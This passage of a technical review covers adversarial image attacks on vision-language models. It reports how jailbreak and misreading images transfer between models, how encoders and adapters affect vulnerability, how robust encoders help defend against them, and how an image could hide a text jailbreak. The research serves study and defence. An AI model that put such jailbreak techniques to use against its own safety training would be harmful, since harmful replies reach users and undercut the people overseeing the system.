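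The image caused only part of that rise, because Cui and colleagues also changed the wording of the requests. Across the four of the five models for which they report separate results, the new wording alone succeeded about 26% of the time on average. Adding an image optimised without the restrictions raised the rate to only 30%, while the full method reached 58%. On LLaVA-1.6, the wording alone succeeded 91% of the time.

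Three small commercial models were harder to attack. On a set of requests that excluded the most harmful ones, the average success rate rose from 20.0% to 32.3%. Image jailbreaks can therefore transfer between separately developed models, but the published gains against commercial models are modest.

### Misreadings transfer more easily

Adversarial images transfer much better when they only make a model misread the picture. In *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Li, Yang and colleagues altered 1,000 COCO photographs using CLIP as the surrogate, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the limit in many studies. None of the seven open models they tested used the same encoder as the surrogate, and they never queried a target while making the images.

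The caption scores in the table are GPT-4o's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how closely a model's captions matched the meaning of human-written ones. The question scores are percentages from VQAv2.

| Model | Captions, original images | Captions, attacked | Questions, original images | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, fine-tuned on COCO captions | 77.3 | 56.1 | 57.9 | 40.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 63.7 | 16.4 | 48.0 | 31.3 |
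| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 82.0 | 43.0 | 81.5 | 60.2 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 73.9 | 26.7 | 76.1 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 80.5 | 26.9 | 81.0 | 52.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 79.6 | 29.9 | 80.2 | 54.9 |
| InternVL3 8B | 79.8 | 27.2 | 79.5 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 42.1 | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| Claude 4.5 | 81.3 | 44.0 | 72.4 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0 | 39.1 | 79.7 | 57.9 |

On average, the open models lost 58% of their caption score and 32% of their question score. The drop in question score probably understates the damage, because a model can often guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. Across the open models, accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 82.7% to 68.7%, while accuracy on questions with other short, non-numeric answers fell from 67.1% to 37.6%.

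Li and colleagues say their Modality Alignment Breaking Attack targets the adapter as well as the encoder, but the attacker has no access to the target's adapter. The method instead uses a substitute that maps CLIP's own image and caption vectors into a smaller shared space, without a language model. The attack therefore directly disrupts CLIP's match between images and captions, so its success isn't evidence that the targets' adapters are weak.

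Other results in the paper suggest that most of the damage happens in the encoder. The size of the language model made little difference. Qwen2.5-VL had similar caption scores under attack with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. InternVL3 models with 6-billion-parameter encoders held up better than those with 300-million-parameter encoders, although they also had larger language models. Two versions of LLaVA with encoders trained to resist adversarial images lost only 6 and 2 points on captions, but they scored about 13 points lower than LLaVA-OneVision on the original images.

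MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 use the same type of encoder, yet MiniGPT-4 lost 74% of its caption score and BLIP-2 lost 27%. Li and colleagues attribute BLIP-2's better result to training more of the model, including the encoder. However, this version of BLIP-2 was trained specifically on COCO captions, so it may have become better at guessing typical COCO captions.

Newer models can be harder to mislead. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both images and their captions, then asked models whether the two matched. One attack succeeded about 69% of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models, but 33% and 47% on the corresponding GPT-5 models.

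### Misreading a picture and changing behaviour

Attackers can also choose which wrong scene a model describes. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) made images that led models to describe a different scene of their choice. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their best success rate was 93% when they sent the target model no trial images, and 97% when they could query it first.

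The high success rate shows that an attack can transfer even when it targets a specific output. Transfer seems to depend on whether the attack changes what a picture appears to show or how the model behaves. To make a model describe a beach, the altered image only has to produce features that the model's encoder associates with beaches. Most encoders have learned to recognise beaches, and the language model then describes those features as it normally would. A jailbreak has to make the language model act against its safety training, which no ordinary picture is meant to do. Its success depends much more on how each adapter and language model process unusual features.

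This explanation is an inference from separate studies, which also differ in their surrogates, image limits and measures of success. A direct test would use the same surrogates and targets for both kinds of attack.

Even if a model's refusals stay intact, misreading an image can be dangerous when a system acts on it. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which adversarial images reduced a self-driving system's route completion rate by 61%.

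### Do shared encoders remove the obstacle?

*Grounding-Driven Attack* divides transfer into two steps. The altered image must change the target encoder's features, and that change must then alter the reply. If the attacker has the target's exact encoder, the first step is certain, but the success of the second still depends on the adapter and language model.

For misreadings, the second step usually follows, as it did in the encoder-only attack on LLaVA. Similar encoders also make it easier to produce a chosen output on another model. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), a replication study, reports much better transfer between models with similar encoders, such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, than between most others. When the encoders differ, the choice of surrogate matters. Images made with CLIP worked on all ten models in the USENIX study, but Mei and colleagues found that images made with the encoders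 of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL rarely worked on other models.

Even with the same encoder, the language model may not rely on the parts of the image that the attack changes most. *Grounding-Driven Attack* compares the fifth of image patches that CLIP attends to most with the fifth that LLaVA attends to most. Of the patches in either set, 11% were in both, which is what two random selections would give. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but this suggests that an attacker who concentrates on CLIP's top patches could waste much of the effort.

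Sharing an encoder does little to help jailbreak images transfer between models. Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed on models that received the same encoder features, so the differences after the encoder were enough to stop them. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* calls this kind of mismatch a natural defence. The defence is weakest when a company fine-tunes a public model and keeps the new weights private, because an attacker can use the public version as a near-copy. How well the attack transfers then depends on how much the fine-tuning changed the model.

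## Would closing the gap stop adversarial images?

If the representation gap makes models vulnerable, an adapter that keeps image tokens close to text embeddings should make adversarial images fail. Making the encoder more robust without narrowing the gap should help very little. A model trained on images and text together should resist attacks, because image tokens were always part of its training. Researchers have built all of these designs, although few did so to test this claim. The evidence for ReGap, for shifting internal states at run time, and for matching vector lengths comes mostly from ordinary images, so it doesn't settle whether closing the gap stops adversarial ones.

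### Building image tokens from text embeddings

Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *AlignVLM*, designed an adapter whose output can't leave the region that text embeddings span. One linear layer converts each encoder feature to the length of the language model's vectors. Another turns the result into a score for each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into weights p. The image token is the weighted average of the text embeddings e:

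z = Σₖ pₖeₖ, where every pₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ pₖ = 1.

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the embeddings. No vector in it can be longer than the longest text embedding, so this design removes the large difference in length that most adapters leave. It also works well on ordinary images. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the same training data, it averaged 58.8 on nine document benchmarks, compared with 53.1 for a perceptron and 50.7 for a resampler.

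A vector can lie inside the convex hull and still be unlike any input the language model gets from text. Text embeddings are isolated points, but the hull also includes everything between them, such as the midpoint between "cat" and "Tuesday", which no text produces. Masry and colleagues averaged the weights over all the patches in 100 document images and found that no token received more than 1.2%. They conclude that image tokens mix many words, but the average would look similar if each patch relied on only a few words and these varied from patch to patch. The highest weights went mostly to punctuation marks, which the model seems to use for blank paper.

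To test robustness, Masry and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every value in the encoder's features. The perceptron's average score fell from 53.1 to 27.5, while the new adapter's fell only from 58.8 to 57.1. They credit the restriction to the convex hull. But they trained the encoder along with each adapter, so the two encoders may produce features of different magnitudes, and the same noise could be relatively stronger for one than for the other.

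Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attack, especially on an adapter that works by averaging, because random errors mostly cancel, while an attacker can choose errors that add up.

An attack on the encoder can also succeed without moving the image token out of the hull. Suppose the adapter mixes only two embeddings, (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "cat". A photograph of a dog gives scores of 3 and 1, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12 and the image token is (0.88, 0.12). An attacker changes the pixels until the scores are 1 and 3, and the token becomes (0.12, 0.88). Both tokens lie on the line between the two embeddings, but the language model will now probably answer "cat".

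*LangBridge* (Liao, Niu and colleagues, 2025) builds image tokens in a similar way from 19,200 common tokens that Llama and Qwen models share. Because the adapter produces weights for these tokens, a different language model can apply the same weights to its own embeddings. An adapter trained with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 worked with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B with little loss of performance and no new caption stage. None of the seven standard benchmarks in the evaluation involves adversarial images.

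It is unclear how tightly LangBridge restricts the image tokens. Liao and colleagues call the weights probabilities, but their formula has no softmax. Without one, the weights could be negative or very large, so combinations of the 19,200 embeddings could normally reach any point in the 4,096-dimensional space.

Sharing a LangBridge adapter between models might even help attacks transfer. Jailbreak images often fail on a second model because its adapter converts the same image into different vectors. Two models with the same LangBridge weights would receive the same mixture of words from the same image. This is only a prediction, and further training of each model could weaken the effect.

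### Images as entries from a fixed table

Some models restrict their image tokens more strictly. Their encoder produces a vector for each position, and a quantiser replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned table, called a codebook. The entries aren't words, but the language model has trained on them, and an attacker can't create new ones.

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked a model of this kind, which combines LLaMA-2-7B with the UniTok image tokenizer. An attack with a budget of 4/255 reduced average accuracy on three sets of questions from 66.9% to 6.4%. Familiar entries gave almost no protection when they described the wrong picture. The order of the entries may still have been unusual, so unfamiliar inputs could have played some role.

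Rounding to the nearest entry absorbs very small changes but can magnify slightly larger ones. For example, if the entries are 0 and 1, a feature of 0.4 still rounds to 0 after moving to 0.45, but rounds to 1 after moving to 0.55.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues then retrained the tokenizer's encoder to resist such changes, leaving the codebook and the language model as they were. Accuracy under attack rose to 39.4%, while accuracy on the original images fell to 59.1%. The improvement under attack therefore came entirely from the encoder.

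### Hardening the encoder

The training method came from *Robust CLIP* (2024), which introduced FARE, the hardened version of CLIP that made LLaVA's captions more robust in Mei and colleagues' tests. If V is the original encoder and V′ the new one, training of this type minimises

max ‖V′(x + δ) − V(x)‖², over all changes δ within the budget,

averaged over many images x. For each image, the program searches for the pixel change that moves the features furthest, then adjusts V′ to bring them back to what CLIP produced for the original. Making no change at all is also within the budget, so the loss keeps the features of ordinary images close to CLIP's. The existing adapter therefore still works, and the representation gap for ordinary images should stay about the same.

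The best results now come from encoders trained on adversarial images from the start. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* tested several encoders in LLaVA-1.5, including AdvXL-CLIP, which was trained on web-scale data with attacked images and captions. Its features differ from CLIP's, so the researchers trained a new adapter and language model using LLaVA's usual recipe. The table gives average CIDEr scores on two captioning datasets and average accuracy on four question-answering datasets, with an attack budget of 8/255. The stronger attack tries several correct answers and repeats the search on images where earlier attempts failed.

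| Encoder | Captions, original | Captions, standard attack | Captions, stronger attack | Questions, original | Questions, standard attack | Questions, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| AdvXL-CLIP | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |

All three encoders have the same architecture, and all three models use a projector, so hardening the encoder can greatly improve security without deliberately bringing image tokens closer to text. The researchers also report that models with robust encoders produced much less toxic text under jailbreak attacks, although they weren't specifically trained to resist jailbreaks.

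Newer methods that keep CLIP's features have improved only slightly on FARE. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports average gains over FARE of 1.8 points on captioning and 1.4 on question answering with the same budget. Requiring compatibility with CLIP may limit what this kind of training can achieve.

These results don't prove that unfamiliar image tokens are harmless. A robust encoder limits how far an attack can move the tokens, so it would help whether the damage came from wrong features or from unfamiliar ones. For a more direct test, the researchers trained LLaVA's projector and language model on attacked images to make the language model familiar with the tokens that attacks produce, while leaving the ordinary CLIP encoder unchanged.

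That training made the model worse. On original images, its caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and its question score from 54.5 to 36.5. Both scores were zero under the stronger attack. The training attacks were weaker than the test attacks, with half the budget and only three steps, so the model may not have been trained on the most damaging tokens. But the same training helped a model with AdvXL-CLIP, raising its scores under the stronger attack from 41.6 to 43.5 on captions and from 25.9 to 30.2 on questions. The adapter and language model could learn to handle attacked images only when the encoder's features were already fairly reliable.

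Using a robust encoder alongside an ordinary one doesn't solve the problem either. In *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), a model with a robust encoder scored 68.0 on VQAv2 and 52.1 under attack with a budget of 4/255. Adding ordinary CLIP raised the clean score to 76.3 but lowered the score under attack to 32.6, slightly below the 34.8 for CLIP alone. The robust features did not protect the combined model from the corrupted ones.

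Measurements after the projector also suggest that the encoder is the source of the vulnerability. With ordinary CLIP, the image tokens for attacked and original pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.53, compared with about 0.95 for the most robust model. Adding random noise to attacked images before CLIP processed them raised the similarity to 0.71 and restored much of the lost performance. Random noise can disrupt an attack because the attack depends on a precise pattern of changes. The researchers recommend adding noise only when the attacker doesn't know exactly what noise will be used.

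*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also describes adversarial attacks as aimed mainly at the encoder, with errors that spread to the rest of the system. The survey lists misalignment between modalities as a separate threat. But in most of its examples of deliberate attacks, the attacker creates the misalignment by moving the image's features or corrupting the training data, rather than exploiting an existing gap.

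Robust encoders do worse than ordinary CLIP on some tests with unattacked images, and they can still be attacked. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, the score on original images was 42.9 with CLIP, 39.0 with AdvXL-CLIP and 31.0 with FARE. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests on naturally difficult images. Mei and colleagues note that an attacker with the encoder's weights can still do significant damage.

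### Models trained on images and text together

*FusionAudit* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) tested 18 open models on 1,500 questions about charts, documents and other images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. It divided the models into three groups. The older models, such as LLaVA-1.5, connect separately trained parts. The other two groups were trained on images and text together at large scale, and the more deeply integrated group processes visual information throughout the language model instead of only receiving it at the input.

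The researchers tested one attack on the encoder's output and two on the whole model, and reported the share of correct answers that each attack turned into wrong ones. The table converts these shares into accuracy on all the questions, assuming that answers that were already wrong stayed wrong. The last column shows accuracy when the attacker can use whichever of the three attacks works on each question. The published overlaps between the attacks give only an upper limit for this accuracy.

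| Model | Integration | Original images | Attack on encoder | Best of three attacks, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Separate parts | 30.7 | 16.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Joint training, input only | 80.1 | 69.4 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Joint training, deep | 82.5 | 75.1 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Joint training, deep | 82.7 | 73.5 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Joint training, deep | 62.7 | 31.3 | 17.3 |

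More deeply integrated models resisted attacks better on average, but all remained vulnerable. Even Qwen3.5 9B, ranked the most robust of the 18 models overall, lost at least half of its correct answers. If training on images and text together removed the cause of the weakness, the losses should have been much smaller.

Integration may not explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues point out that models that differ in integration also differ in family, size and training data. LLaVA-1.5 also read charts and documents so poorly that some of its correct answers were probably guesses, which are easy to overturn. When a model ran out of memory, the researchers calculated the attack on a smaller image and scaled the noise up to full size, which may have weakened attacks on models that process large images.

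The small effect of the encoder attack on Qwen models is also hard to interpret. The attack compared all the encoder's features as a single vector, so patches whose features had very large magnitudes could dominate. If feature magnitudes vary widely in Qwen, the attack may have focused largely on a few patches. Attacks that targeted the answer directly did far more damage.

Earlier research on much smaller networks found the opposite trend. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) found that models that combined their inputs early were less robust than models that processed each input separately and combined the results at the end. It attributes this to early mixing, which lets an attacked input influence how the network processes the others. Deep integration could therefore help an attacker in some designs.

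All 18 models in *FusionAudit* have a vision encoder, so it doesn't test the strictest version of the idea. The newest encoder-free models, such as Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling, appear to have no published adversarial tests. The closest evidence is on Meta's Chameleon, which was trained from scratch on text and image tokens in one shared vocabulary, although a separately trained tokenizer converts its images. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) found that unrestricted adversarial images raised Chameleon's rate of harmful replies from 2.5% to 47.5% when the model processed them normally.

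Chameleon's language model never had a text-only training stage that could make image tokens foreign to it, so the representation gap can't be the whole cause of such failures. But Chameleon is an old and fairly weak model. According to *EVEv2* (2025), it scored 25.4 on MMMU, against 35.3 for LLaVA-1.5 and 32.6 for EVE, which has no separate encoder. EVE also matched LLaVA-1.5 on GQA, with 62.6 against 62.0, so a model without a separate encoder can still be accurate on ordinary images. It is still unknown whether removing the encoder makes a model any safer.

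### How much choice does an image give an attacker?

Even when an attacker can change the pixels only slightly, an image allows far more possible inputs than a short text prompt. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 338,688 colour values in one of LLaVA-1.5's input images can take up to 17 levels. Choosing one of the possible images takes up to

338,688 × log₂ 17 ≈ 1.4 million bits.

Fifty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 give only 50 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 750 bits. An attacker would need about 92,500 tokens of text to have as many options as the image provides.

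Closing the representation gap wouldn't change the number of possible images. The gap describes where image tokens lie as a group, but an attack depends on which tokens a particular image produces. Even if each of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens had to be an exact copy of one of the 32,000 text embeddings, an image could still carry up to 576 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 8,600 bits, over 11 times as much as the fifty-token prompt. If the encoder responded to the right pixel changes, an attacker could in principle use them to send a text jailbreak that a person viewing the image wouldn't notice.

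A useful adapter can't close this channel, because it has to produce different tokens for different pictures. Better reading can also make a model easier to deceive. Zhang and colleagues added wrong answers to images as natural-looking text, such as a label on a chart. This overturned 28.2% of correct answers in the most deeply integrated models and 15.3% in the older ones, which are worse at reading. These edits are visible and don't depend on unusual vectors. In 98 of 100 cases they checked with one model, covering the added text restored the correct answer.

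The number of possible inputs is a poor measure of how easy a model is to exploit. If a system passes on only one bit, whether a traffic light is red or green, an attacker who can flip that bit controls every decision that depends on it.

Conversely, an attack can change almost all of an image's tokens and still fail. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked two models that classify images, even the failed attacks changed 125 or 126 of an image's 128 tokens on average. The new tokens evidently preserved enough of the meaning for the model to recognise the image.

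Hardened encoders also show that vulnerability can change while capacity stays the same. CLIP and AdvXL-CLIP accept the same range of pixel changes and give the language model the same number of image tokens, but LLaVA kept far more of its captioning ability under attack when it used AdvXL-CLIP as its encoder.
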